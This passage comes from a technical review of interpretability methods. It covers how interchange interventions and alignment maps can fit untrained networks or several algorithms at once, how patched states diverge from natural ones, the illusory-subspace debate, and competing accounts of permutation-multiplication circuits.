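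They then fitted maps to the first layer of a network with random weights. In the best of five runs, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with 50% for chance. The test swaps used new vectors, so the map had not simply memorized its training pairs. A layer with random weights still carries most of the information about its input, and a trained map can use that information to compute whether two vectors match.

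The IIA of the rival model that only stores the first vector stayed around 50% with every kind of map. A reversible network reached an IIA above 99% when fitted to 1,000 training swaps, but when fitted to the full training set it did not exceed 55%, even on the training data. Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same state among 1,280,000, so the information was probably present. However, the trained network had moved the states of inputs with the same "same or different" values very close together. In the third layer, the smallest distance between two such states was about 0.0003, compared with 0.015 for inputs whose values differed. The map that exists according to the theorem would have to separate these states, and the reversible network probably lacked the capacity to do so.

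The language-model experiments used indirect object identification and the Pythia models, which come with checkpoints from throughout training. The high-level model has one variable, the order of the names. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the order is ABBA, so the answer is the first name, Juana. If the order is ABAB, the answer is the second name. The swaps replaced half of the coordinates in the middle layer.

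With a non-linear map, the IIA was 100% for randomly initialised models of all four sizes, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models could also be aligned to the algorithm after training, though less well, and they never learn the task at all. In the largest model, the complexity of the map that was needed fell as training went on:

| Map | IIA for the 410-million-parameter model |
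|---|---|
| Non-linear, eight layers | Nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including before training |
| Non-linear, four layers | Mostly high, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, one or two layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear | Close to perfect only at the end, rising roughly with the model's accuracy |

The model itself began to solve the task at around step 3,000. The result is fairly robust, but in a repetition with five other training runs, one model learned the task and still could not be aligned. Sutter and colleagues suspect they did not train that model's alignment map well enough.

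These untrained models break the theorem's last assumption, since they do not solve the task. This matters little because the proof requires the network to be right only in step 4, when the swap changes nothing. In every other case, the map can be chosen to produce a state that gives the predicted answer. Randomly drawn pairs seldom contain the same input twice, so a model that guesses can still score close to 100%. The hierarchical equality experiments also fall outside the theorem because they use vectors of real numbers, which form an uncountable set. The experiments show the same mechanism in cases that the theorem does not strictly cover.

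A map that works on new sentences may still fail on new names. In the main language experiment, the test sentences were new but used the same names as the fitting sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for fitting and testing, no map worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained one, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. The map for the untrained model was apparently fitted to particular names, while the trained model has a representation of name order that does not depend on them. This comparison covers only one model and one layer, but it is the study's clearest sign that fitting an algorithm to a network differs from finding one there.

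### Several algorithms for one network

Untrained networks are an extreme case, and a researcher would rarely mistake one for a network that has learned an algorithm. It is harder to tell which of two algorithms a network uses to solve its task. Sutter and colleagues tested this on networks whose algorithm they had chosen.

The input is six vectors, x1 to x6, and the answer is "true" if x3 = x4 and at least one of the other two pairs matches (x1 = x2 or x5 = x6). One algorithm, And-Or, computes "x3 = x4" and "x1 = x2 or x5 = x6", then checks whether both are true. Another, And-Or-And, computes "x1 = x2 and x3 = x4" and "x3 = x4 and x5 = x6", then checks whether at least one is true. The two algorithms give the same answer on every input because of the distributive law of logic.

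Sutter and colleagues trained one network to keep the variables of And-Or in fixed groups of neurons in its second layer, and another to do the same with And-Or-And. Then they froze both networks and fitted maps for both algorithms:

| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Map | IIA of And-Or | IIA of And-Or-And |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or | Linear | About 100% | About 65% |
| And-Or | Non-linear | About 100% | About 100% |
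| And-Or-And | Linear | About 75% | About 100% |
| And-Or-And | Non-linear | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, but non-linear maps could not distinguish the two. Generalization tests could not distinguish them either, because both algorithms give the same output on every input. Which algorithm the network implements still matters if it later makes mistakes. And-Or checks whether x3 = x4 only once, but if the network implements And-Or-And and a fault affects only one variable, it may get that comparison wrong when combining it with the first pair and not when combining it with the last.

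Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) had already shown in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that explanations of this kind need not be unique. Sutter and colleagues summarize the work as showing that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with several subspaces of it. Some of this is harmless, because one algorithm can be a coarser description of another. For example, "Compare the first pair, then do the rest in one step" is a coarser description of the natural algorithm for hierarchical equality, and both can be true of one network. And-Or and And-Or-And divide the work differently, so neither is a coarser description of the other.

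### Implementing an algorithm and explaining a system

Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised an earlier version of this problem. They argued that if computing only means that a system's states can be matched to a program's states, then almost any object computes almost anything. For example, we can label the successive physical states of a rock so that they follow the steps of any program. David Chalmers (1996) replied that the matching must also hold for what would have happened in other circumstances, and that each part of the program's state must correspond to its own part of the system. The interchange test seems to meet the first requirement because it checks what happens under interventions. Geiger and colleagues therefore see the theorem as a stronger triviality argument that also affects causal accounts of computation.

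They accept its conclusion. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if some translation of the system's states makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the system, and they are willing to place no limit on the translation. They take this view because a causal account should let us control a system and predict what would happen if we changed it, and even a very contrived map lets us do both. With the map for the D1–D2 circuit, for example, we can set B1 and B2 independently and always get the output the algorithm predicts.

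But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. We usually want an explanation to help us predict behaviour we have not yet observed, such as what the system will do with new inputs, after more training, or on untested parts of a loosely defined task. Geiger and colleagues argue that this requires the algorithm's variables to correspond to representations that are "native to how the system works". B1 and B2 do not meet this requirement in the D1–D2 circuit. If they did, a fault in D1 should lead to wrong answers, but it would have no effect because nothing reads D1.

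This distinction seems right, but it does not yet give researchers a test. Geiger and colleagues do not say how to recognize a native representation before seeing whether it supports good predictions, and they expect the right restrictions on maps to vary between kinds of system and task. If successful prediction is the only sign of a native representation, a pass on the interchange test cannot replace testing on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues are also somewhat reassured that contrived maps are hard to find, and say that multi-layer reversible networks could not learn them. That is true of the map for the algorithm that stores the first vector, but the same kind of network learned most of the other maps almost perfectly.

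### Ways to restrict the map

Allowing only linear maps is the most common restriction, and some evidence supports it. It rules out the map for the D1–D2 circuit, it identified the right algorithm in the And-Or experiment, and in the largest Pythia model the linear score rose along with accuracy. But it can miss variables that a network stores non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, in which the direction of a vector stores a symbol and its length stores the symbol's position. They know of no pretrained large language model with a causal variable stored non-linearly, but most of the searches they cite looked only for variables stored linearly. Sutter and colleagues also suspect that even a linear map may learn some of the task, because the IIA of linear maps in the Pythia experiments was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy.

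A complexity penalty would allow non-linear maps but count their complexity against them. The Pythia results suggest that this could work, because the trained model needs a much simpler map than the untrained one. But it is hard to decide how much extra IIA justifies an extra layer. Researchers had the same argument about probes, the classifiers that read information from a network's internal states. They proposed measuring accuracy and complexity together, or measuring the length of the shortest description of the data, but according to Sutter and colleagues, they never settled the question. Reporting IIA for a range of maps, as in the Pythia table above, at least lets readers see the trade-off between IIA and complexity.

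Another approach is to require a closer match between the high-level model and the network. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* defines a "mechanism-level" abstraction, in which the results of interventions must agree and each step of the high-level model must also correspond to a particular arrangement of the network's parts. How often real explanations meet this condition is still an open question.

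Random-network baselines are easier to apply. The researcher fits the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network and compares the scores. If the untrained copy scores 80%, training accounts for at most 20 points of a trained network's 100%. If the untrained copy scores 100%, as untrained Pythia did, a perfect score for the trained model is no evidence that it learned the algorithm. This baseline shows whether training made a difference, but not which algorithm the network learned. In the And-Or experiment, both algorithms fit both trained networks, so subtracting an untrained network's score would not have identified the right one for either network.

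Testing on held-out values revealed the problem with the map for the untrained Pythia model, but the map for the untrained hierarchical equality network still scored well on new vectors because it had learned a rule for comparing vectors rather than facts about particular ones. The random-network baseline detects this case, so it makes sense to combine the two checks by fitting the map on one set of names or values, testing it on another, and repeating the process with an untrained copy of the network. A large gap between the trained and untrained networks' scores is good evidence that training gave the network something the map could not supply by itself. With a non-linear map, the gap is still not evidence for one algorithm over another that gives the same answers.

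## When the intervention creates states the network never reaches

A swap can mislead even when the alignment map is simple and fits new inputs well, because the patched state may be one that no real input produces. The later layers still compute an output from that state, and the interchange test counts that output, so the result may reflect behaviour that the network never shows in use.

Suppose a layer's state consists of two numbers, and the states for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). The source state is (1, 0) and the base state is (0, 1), both on its edge. Swapping the source's first number into the base state gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call such states divergent representations. They prove that coordinate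 swaps always stay among the natural states only if those states include every combination of the values each coordinate can take. A box with sides parallel to the axes meets this condition. A disc, an ellipsoid or a tilted box does not, so enough swaps will produce a divergent state.

### Measuring the divergence

To see how far real interventions stray, Grant and colleagues compare a set of natural states $\mathcal{H}$ with a set of patched states $\hat{\mathcal{H}}$. Their main measure is the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD), the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the points of one set to turn it into the other. Two samples of natural states also differ a little by chance, so they subtract that difference:

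$$\text{Divergence}=\mathrm{EMD}(\mathcal{H},\hat{\mathcal{H}})-\mathrm{EMD}(\mathcal{H},\mathcal{H}')$$

Here $\mathcal{H}'$ is a second sample of natural states. The paper also tries other measures, such as the distance from each patched state to the nearest natural one.

Grant and colleagues tested three methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two groups of states to a single state. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that describes a state as a combination of a few features, and the intervention replaces the state with that reconstruction. Boundless DAS is a version of DAS that also learns how large the subspace should be. All three methods produced patched states that were further from the natural states than a second natural sample was. Grant and colleagues point out that this does not make the methods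 or their published findings wrong, because some divergence does not affect the claim a researcher wants to make.

### Harmless divergence

Divergence is harmless when the later layers ignore it. The slides by Grant and colleagues give a small example, a layer with the weights

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

Both rows depend only on the difference between the two incoming numbers, so the layer turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), and adding (1, 1) to a state changes nothing downstream. For example, the layer gives (2, 4) for both (3, 1) and (4, 2). Even if no real input produces (4, 2), a patch that creates it has the same effect as one that creates (3, 1). The directions that a layer's weights turn into zero make up its null space.

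A change outside the null space can also leave a later layer's output the same. If the layer uses only the sign of a number, replacing 5 with 2 makes no difference, even if the network never produces a 2 together with the rest of that state.

Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on the claim. In the matrix example, the total stays the same but the separate products change, which matters if we want to know what each weight contributes. The slides distinguish finding "a" pathway that does something from finding "the" pathway that does it. A patch that works through an unnatural state can support the claim that a pathway exists, but it is poor evidence that the network normally uses that pathway.

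### Pernicious divergence

A divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but affects the output after the patch. Grant and colleagues construct a network whose state has four numbers, h1 to h4, which feed three units:

- u1 = max(0, 0.75 h1 + 0.25 h2 + 0.5 h4 − 0.5)
- u2 = max(0, h2 − 0.5)
- u3 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

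The network adds the three units and answers "A" if the total is positive and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The average class-A state minus the average class-B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), so mean-difference patching adds this vector to a class-B state to turn the answer into "A":

| State | u1 | u2 | u3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
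| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch produces the answer "A" for both class-B states, but for the first, that answer comes entirely from u3, which is 0 for every natural state. A researcher who looked only at the answers would count both as successes.

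The same patched state can cause a problem that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a class C and a number c that comes from the context. The score for A is now u1 + u2 + 0.5 u3, the score for B is always 0.25, and the score for C is u3 + c − 1. For the first patched state, A and B tie at 0.25, and the network breaks the tie in favour of A. If c is 0, C scores −0.5 and the patch appears to work. If c is 0.9, C scores 0.4 and wins, whereas without the patch it would score −0.1 and lose. They call this a dormant behavioural change. Ruling it out would require testing every possible context, which is not feasible.

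### Training the map to stay close to natural states

DAS normally learns its map from outputs alone, so nothing in its training discourages unnatural states. Grant and colleagues add a second objective, the counterfactual latent (CL) loss, which an earlier paper by Grant had introduced. Suppose a swap should produce a state in which one variable has the value u and another has the value w. The researcher collects natural states from inputs that really have those values and averages them. This average, $h_{CL}$, is the target for the patched state $\hat h$:

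$$\mathcal{L}_{CL}=\tfrac12\lVert \hat h-h_{CL}\rVert^2-\tfrac12\cos(\hat h,h_{CL}),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{total}=\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{CL}+\mathcal{L}_{DAS}$$

The loss falls as the patched state gets closer to the target in both distance and direction. The coefficient $\epsilon$ sets how heavily this loss is weighted relative to the usual DAS objective. In a price-comparison task with a 7-billion-parameter model, small values of $\epsilon$ reduced the EMD without lowering IIA.

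Grant and colleagues then modified the loss so that it applies only within the subspaces assigned to variables, and trained the map with this loss alone. They tested it on a small network with simulated input states from ten classes. Two numbers in each state determined the class and sixteen others were noise. The EMD along the two relevant dimensions was 0.032 with ordinary DAS training and 0.007 with the modified loss. IIA was almost the same, at 0.997 and 0.9988 respectively, so IIA alone would hardly have revealed the difference.

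In a harder test, Grant and colleagues fitted the map on one cluster of classes and evaluated it on another cluster with different spacing. The modified loss gave a higher IIA there too. Across 30 training runs, each 0.1 increase in EMD was associated with a drop of about 3.4 percentage points in IIA on the other cluster, and EMD accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA. These runs mix three training objectives, so part of the correlation may reflect other differences between the objectives. The modified loss has been tried only on simulated states, and Grant and colleagues stress that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway.

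An average of natural states is not always natural, so it can be a poor target. In the three-unit network, the average of the two class-A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). This state sets all three units to 0, so the network answers "B". Grant and colleagues also suggest moving a patched state to the nearest mixture of natural states, which is this same average for both patched states in the table. They take the disappearance of the "A" answer as confirmation that divergence caused that answer, but this is weak evidence if the network misclassifies the average of the class-A states.

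### The earlier dispute about illusory subspaces

Researchers had already debated one kind of pernicious divergence. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned that a subspace can pass the interchange test even if the network doesn't use it. Their construction combines a causally disconnected direction, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output, with a dormant direction, which could change the output but hardly varies between natural inputs. When values are swapped along a mixture of the two, the variation in the disconnected direction activates the dormant one.

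Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units, H1 = x, H2 = 0 and H3 = x, and its output is 0 × H1 + 2 × H2 + 1 × H3. H1 is disconnected, H2 is dormant, and H3 does the work. For a single direction $v$ of length 1, the DAS swap reduces to

$$h'=h(b)+\big(v\cdot h(s)-v\cdot h(b)\big)\,v$$

With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, the states (H1, H2, H3) are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the component along the direction that weights H1 and H2 equally changes the base state to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the swap had changed x to 5, although H3 is still 1.

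Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on indirect object identification. DAS searched for a direction that holds the position of the names, first in the hidden neurons of an MLP (a block that processes the state at each position separately) in layer 8, and then in the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output). An MLP in this model has 3,072 hidden neurons but only 768 outputs, so its outgoing weights have a large null space. To check how much a direction depends on that null space, they removed the part of the direction that lies in it and repeated the swap with the remainder. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) give these results in the published version of the paper:

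| What the swap replaces | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP state | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

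The lead is the right name's score minus the wrong name's, so a reduction of more than 100% puts the wrong name ahead on average. Swapping the MLP state along the MLP direction alone changes the lead considerably, although swapping the whole state barely changes it. Most of that direction's effect disappears when its null-space part is removed. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect after the same removal, and Makelov and colleagues present it as a success for DAS.

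The effect also appeared in attempts to change facts, such as which city a landmark is in. Every swap along a single direction roughly corresponds to a small edit of the network's weights. This may explain why researchers can successfully edit a fact in layers that do not seem to store it.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" and argued that good explanations also fail the null-space check. In the copying network, everyone agrees that H3 is the right answer, and swapping it gives 5. But H3's direction has a null-space part, and swapping H3 without that part gives only 1.8. By this standard, H3 loses 80% of its effect and looks illusory.

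The objection is sound, and the misleading direction does better than H3 on this check, with an output of 2.6. In a footnote, Wu and colleagues say that the original code rescales the remainder to length 1, which they expect to make H3 look even worse. In this example, rescaling makes H3 look better, bringing the output back to 5. It does the same for the misleading direction, so we can't use either version of the check to tell the two apart here.

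Wu and colleagues also questioned the experiments. The MLP direction changed the answer in only about 4% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had emphasized the change in the lead, which can shrink by a large fraction without affecting any answers. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the lead halves but the prediction stays the same. The factual-recall experiment fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so the direction only had to reproduce one known answer. The published version of the original paper, which adds Geiger as a co-author, says the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

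The later work supports Makelov and colleagues on the mechanism. Activating a direction that does not vary between natural inputs is divergence by definition, and that divergence can make a swap give the right output. Wu and colleagues were right that dependence on the null space does not make an explanation bad, but wrong that interchange interventions stay among the natural states "by construction". In the copying network, H1 and H3 are always equal on real inputs, so even the good swap, which gives (1, 0, 5), creates a state that never occurs. That divergence is harmless to the claim about H3 because nothing reads H1.

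The two swaps also show that being closer to a natural state doesn't necessarily make a swap more reliable. The misleading state (3, 2, 1) is 2.45 from the nearest natural state, while (1, 0, 5) is 2.83 away, so a researcher who kept the closer one would choose the wrong swap.

Makelov and colleagues note another possible reading of such cases, in which a component contains two subspaces that both carry the variable but whose effects normally cancel. Grant and colleagues give an example with the output h1 − h2 + 0.5 h3 + 0.5 h4, where h1 and h2 are always equal. The states (1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 3, −1, −1) give outputs of 1 and −1. Copying only h2 from the second state (the source) into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), whose output is −1, the same as the source's. So h2 carries information and affects the output, but on natural inputs h1 always cancels its effect. Both groups consider exact cancellation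 unlikely in real models.

### Checks a reader can ask for

A study that relies on swaps should report how far its patched states diverge from natural ones, with a second natural sample as the baseline. It also helps to check which units the patch activates, because distance does not separate good swaps from bad ones. In the copying network, H2 is 0 on every real input and stays at 0 after the good swap, but the misleading swap raises it to 2. Many language models use units that are rarely exactly 0, so in those models each unit's value has to be compared with its normal range.

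Comparing a subspace swap with a swap of the whole state cast doubt on the CausalGym scores, and it would also have raised doubts about GPT-2's MLP direction. Readers should also look for the share of answers that changed on pairs the search did not use, and for results in several contexts.

Grant and colleagues propose a more direct test of harmlessness. It estimates the difference between a patched state and nearby natural states of the intended class, adds it to many other natural states and checks whether any outputs change. But it checks only outputs. If the intended class in the copying network is x = 5, both swaps pass, because each patched state differs from (5, 0, 5) by a vector in the null space.

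Zero and mean ablation can also create states the network never reaches, as mean ablation did in the thirteen-unit network. If a researcher replaces each of the four numbers in the three-unit network with its average over class-A inputs, the only information lost is which of the two class-A states was present. The correct output doesn't depend on that information, but the network now outputs "B" for every class-A input. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the network needs the lost information to classify these inputs correctly. Resample ablation of the whole layer avoids this error because it inserts a state the network does reach, but resampling only one of several components can still create a combination it never reaches.

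## Networks that generalize but fit no compact algorithm

A network can also answer every new input correctly yet fail the interchange test for a researcher's proposed algorithm. The smallest example is the D1–D2 circuit for hierarchical equality, which passed that test only with a contrived alignment map.

### A circuit that is always right and fails the swap

The circuit is right on all 16 binary inputs because its output copies D2, which computes the answer in one step. D1 records whether the first pair matches, so it always equals B1. But no other part of the circuit uses D1, which is why swapping it as if it were B1 gave an IIA of only 50%. Removing D1 by fixing it at 0, at 1 or at its value on another input leaves all 16 answers right. Fixing D2 instead drops accuracy to 50%.

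The contrived map recovered B2 as XNOR(D1, D2). This works because D2 equals XNOR(B1, B2), and a second XNOR with B1 undoes the first. To see how unnatural this re-description is, consider what we would have to do to the circuit to set each variable of the algorithm:

| Change to the algorithm | Matching change to the circuit |
|---|---|
| Set B1 to 1 | Fix D1 at 1 and make D2 compute XNOR(A3, A4) |
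| Set B1 to 0 | Fix D1 at 0 and make D2 compute the opposite of XNOR(A3, A4) |
| Set B2 to 1 | Leave D1 alone and make D2 compute XNOR(A1, A2) |
| Set B2 to 0 | Leave D1 alone and make D2 compute the opposite of XNOR(A1, A2) |

Each row here gives D2 a new rule with fewer inputs, whereas in a circuit with separate units for B1 and B2, each row would override one unit. The right change also depends on earlier changes. Geiger and colleagues note that once we have fixed B2, setting B1 means turning D2 into a constant.

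One account gives three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property: the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property. D1 meets the first condition but not the second. The re-described variables have the right effects, but only through operations that rewrite the circuit, so it seems odd to say the circuit ever compares the second pair.

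### What a failed abstraction can mean

There are at least three ways to read such a failure in an accurate network:

- No compact algorithm exists. The network gets its answers from a large table or from many narrow rules, like the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic.
- Nobody has proposed the right algorithm. The network runs a compact one, but it isn't the one under test.
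- The compact part is real but incomplete. The network roughly follows the proposed algorithm, and the details that the proposal leaves out affect its answers on new inputs.

An algorithm that goes from the inputs to the answer in one step has no intermediate variable to swap, so it fits any accurate network. "No compact algorithm" therefore has to mean that no algorithm that breaks the work into simpler steps fits the network.

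How to interpret the D1–D2 circuit depends on what happens inside D2. D2 could be a table with 16 rows, or it could count the ones and check whether the total is even, like the counting network from the first section. Counting would be a compact algorithm, but no swap of D1 could reveal it.

Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that a simple algorithm describes incompletely. Suppose the network wrongly treats one mismatched pair as a match. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, while the ordinary algorithm does not. They suggest that the ordinary algorithm may still be the better explanation, because it is simpler and lets us call the exception a mistake. This seems reasonable if exceptions are rare. But exceptions may be common on new inputs, and the simple algorithm can then predict the network's behavior badly even if it worked well on familiar inputs.

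### Simplified models of a bracket-matching network

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured how bad such predictions can get. They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on strings of balanced brackets, such as "([]{})". The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. The task was to predict the type of each closing bracket, and they scored only closing brackets at least ten positions away from their opening brackets.

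In a previously known, hand-written algorithm for two such layers, the first layer computes the current depth by subtracting the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones. The second layer finds the most recent opening bracket at that depth, whose type is the answer. Plots of the trained networks' internal states suggest something similar, with extra details such as a strong signal for whether the depth is odd or even. Friedman and colleagues did not run interchange interventions, so this resemblance is weaker evidence than a successful intervention would be.

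An attention head compares a vector at the current position (the query) with a vector at each available position (the key), and draws most information from the positions that match best. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's head in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions along which keys and queries vary most, using singular value decomposition (SVD) on 1,000 training strings.
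- They sorted the keys and queries of those strings into clusters, and replaced each vector with the centre of the nearest cluster.
- They used one-hot attention, which takes information only from the best-matching position. This change does not depend on any data.

They then compared the simplified networks with the originals on strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training, on strings with new patterns, and on strings nested more than ten deep:

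| Test strings | Accuracy of the original | Keys and queries cut to four dimensions | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | 100% | Nearly 100% agreement with the original | Close match |
| Unseen structures | Nearly 100% | Falls well behind the original | Close match |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% | Falls behind the original | Slightly more accurate than the original |

A researcher who had checked the four-dimensional version only on seen structures would have wrongly expected the network to fail on unseen ones. The clusters gave the same kind of gap. One-hot attention instead overestimates how well the network generalizes. On deep strings, the original network sometimes gives the right bracket the most attention but spreads too much of the rest over wrong ones, and one-hot attention removes that spread.

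The errors suggest what the SVD loses. With eight dimensions, the simplified network did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. On short strings with unseen structures, its attention tended to fall an even number of positions too early. Matching brackets always have an even number of brackets between them, so the simplified network seems to keep the odd-or-even signal and lose the finer information that separates, say, depth 4 from depth 6.

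This is consistent with the compact part being real but incomplete. The simplification method may also explain part of the gap, because the SVD directions were computed only from training strings. Friedman and colleagues think that including unusual strings might close some of the gap. But more varied data may not be enough, because SVD keeps the directions with the most variation, and a direction with little variation can still be essential for rare inputs.

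Friedman and colleagues repeated the SVD experiment on a more practical task, predicting the next character of computer code. The networks had four layers with four heads each and were trained on Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. They simplified one head at a time and counted how often the network's prediction stayed the same, using only characters that the original network predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. There was no clear gap between new Java functions with familiar nesting depths and more deeply nested ones, perhaps because other clues in human-written code also indicate which bracket comes next.

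The gap between languages was larger for closing brackets and for words that had appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords. A single head caused most of the gap for repeated words. Cutting it to 16 dimensions reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on another language. This head appears to be part of an "induction head", a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed. This suggests that simplification does the most harm where the network has to use one exact piece of information from its context.

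A third task was to turn instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. There was no clear gap for a verb that appeared only on its own in training, and a small gap for longer commands. All these networks are small, and each experiment simplified only one head at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit, which was not tested, might produce larger gaps.

### Two accounts of networks that multiply permutations

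Research on networks that multiply permutations shows how easily a plausible algorithm can be the wrong one. A permutation is a reordering of items, and multiplying two permutations means applying the right one first and then the left one. Five items have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 pairs to multiply. Small networks with one hidden layer first memorize the training pairs, and much later begin to get held-out pairs right.

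Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that these networks use representation theory. In this branch of mathematics, a representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to multiplying the permutations. An irreducible representation is one that does not split into smaller ones. For inputs $a$ and $b$ and a representation $\rho$, their algorithm has three steps:

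1. Turn the inputs into the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. Score each possible answer $c$ by the trace of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, which is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The trace is highest when $c = ab$.

The main network relied mostly on a representation with four-by-four matrices. The trace in this representation is the number of items that $c$ and the right answer send to the same place, minus one. The right answer therefore scores 4, and no other answer scores more than 2, because two different permutations of five items agree on at most three of them.

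The evidence seemed to support this algorithm strongly. The traces from this representation and a simpler one explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores, and the two representations accounted for almost all of the input weights. In the hidden layer, deleting the part for $\rho(ab)$ for the four-by-four matrices raised the loss (the error measure used in training) from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Deleting only the parts for $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ made no difference, as the algorithm predicts.

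In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that most neurons take only a few distinct values, and that each value belongs to a coset. A coset is a set of permutations obtained by multiplying every member of a subgroup by one permutation. For example, all permutations that send item 1 to place 5 form a coset.

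One kind of neuron checks whether the product belongs to that coset, meaning whether it sends 1 to 5. For example, the five items could have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The left input contributes the value of the item it sends to place 5, and the right input contributes minus the value of the item to which it sends 1. If these are the same item, the product sends 1 to 5 and the contributions cancel. Otherwise the sum is positive or negative. The neuron turns negative sums into 0, so it needs a partner with the signs reversed to detect them. If either neuron is active, the product does not send 1 to 5. There are 25 such checks, one for each pairing of an item with a place, and together they identify the product.

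This account predicts much the same output scores as the first one. The right answer belongs to five of the 25 cosets, and the number of cosets it shares with another answer equals the number of items on which the two answers agree. This number is the trace plus one, so a correlation between scores and traces cannot show that the network multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication in the hidden layer, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number. Neurons for the same coset had similar effects on the output, with an average correlation of 81.4%. Neurons for related subgroups had an average correlation of −0.2%, even though they often use the same representation.

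Stander and colleagues then tested predictions that follow from the cancelling sums, on 128 networks:

| Change to the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Reverse the sign of both contributions | 100% |
| Reverse the sign of the left or right contribution only | 0% |
| Exchange the left and right inputs' internal codes | 1% |
| Use the size of each sum and ignore its sign | 100% |

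The last change also lowered the loss, which makes sense if a negative sum carries the same information as a positive one. The matrix account does not predict this drop. In a separate ablation, removing the neurons without a coset pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks.

### An account that contains both

Neither proposal was complete. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that the matrices of a representation rearrange a small set of vectors, and that each neuron projects these vectors onto one direction. The four-by-four matrices rearrange five vectors, one per item, and a neuron's projections of them are the numbers it assigns to the items. Such a weight pattern lies within a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues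 had observed. Wu and colleagues prove that any pattern with both properties has this form.

What the earlier accounts lacked was a precise description of how the neurons work together. In the new circuit, all 25 combinations of two vectors are present and every neuron uses the same numbers. For permutations of five items, its formula then simplifies to

$$\text{score}(z)=K-\sum_{i=1}^{5}\max\big(0,\;v(x^{-1}(z(i)))-v(y(i))\big)$$

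Here $x$ is the left input, $y$ the right input, $z$ a possible answer, $v(k)$ the number of item $k$, and $K$ a constant. If $z$ is the right answer, $x^{-1}(z(i))$ equals $y(i)$ for every item, so the sum is 0. For any other $z$, some of the five differences are not 0. Since they always add up to 0, at least one is positive, and the score is lower.

The formula also shows where this circuit differs from the trace. Suppose that both inputs leave every item in place, and the numbers are again 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. An answer that swaps items 1 and 2 scores $K-2$, and one that swaps items 1 and 5 scores $K-8$. The trace gives both answers the same score, because each leaves three items in place. If the main network of Chughtai and colleagues runs such a circuit, the difference lies in the 15% of variance that the traces left unexplained. They had found that deleting this part did not raise the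 loss, but it may still have contained evidence of which algorithm the network runs.

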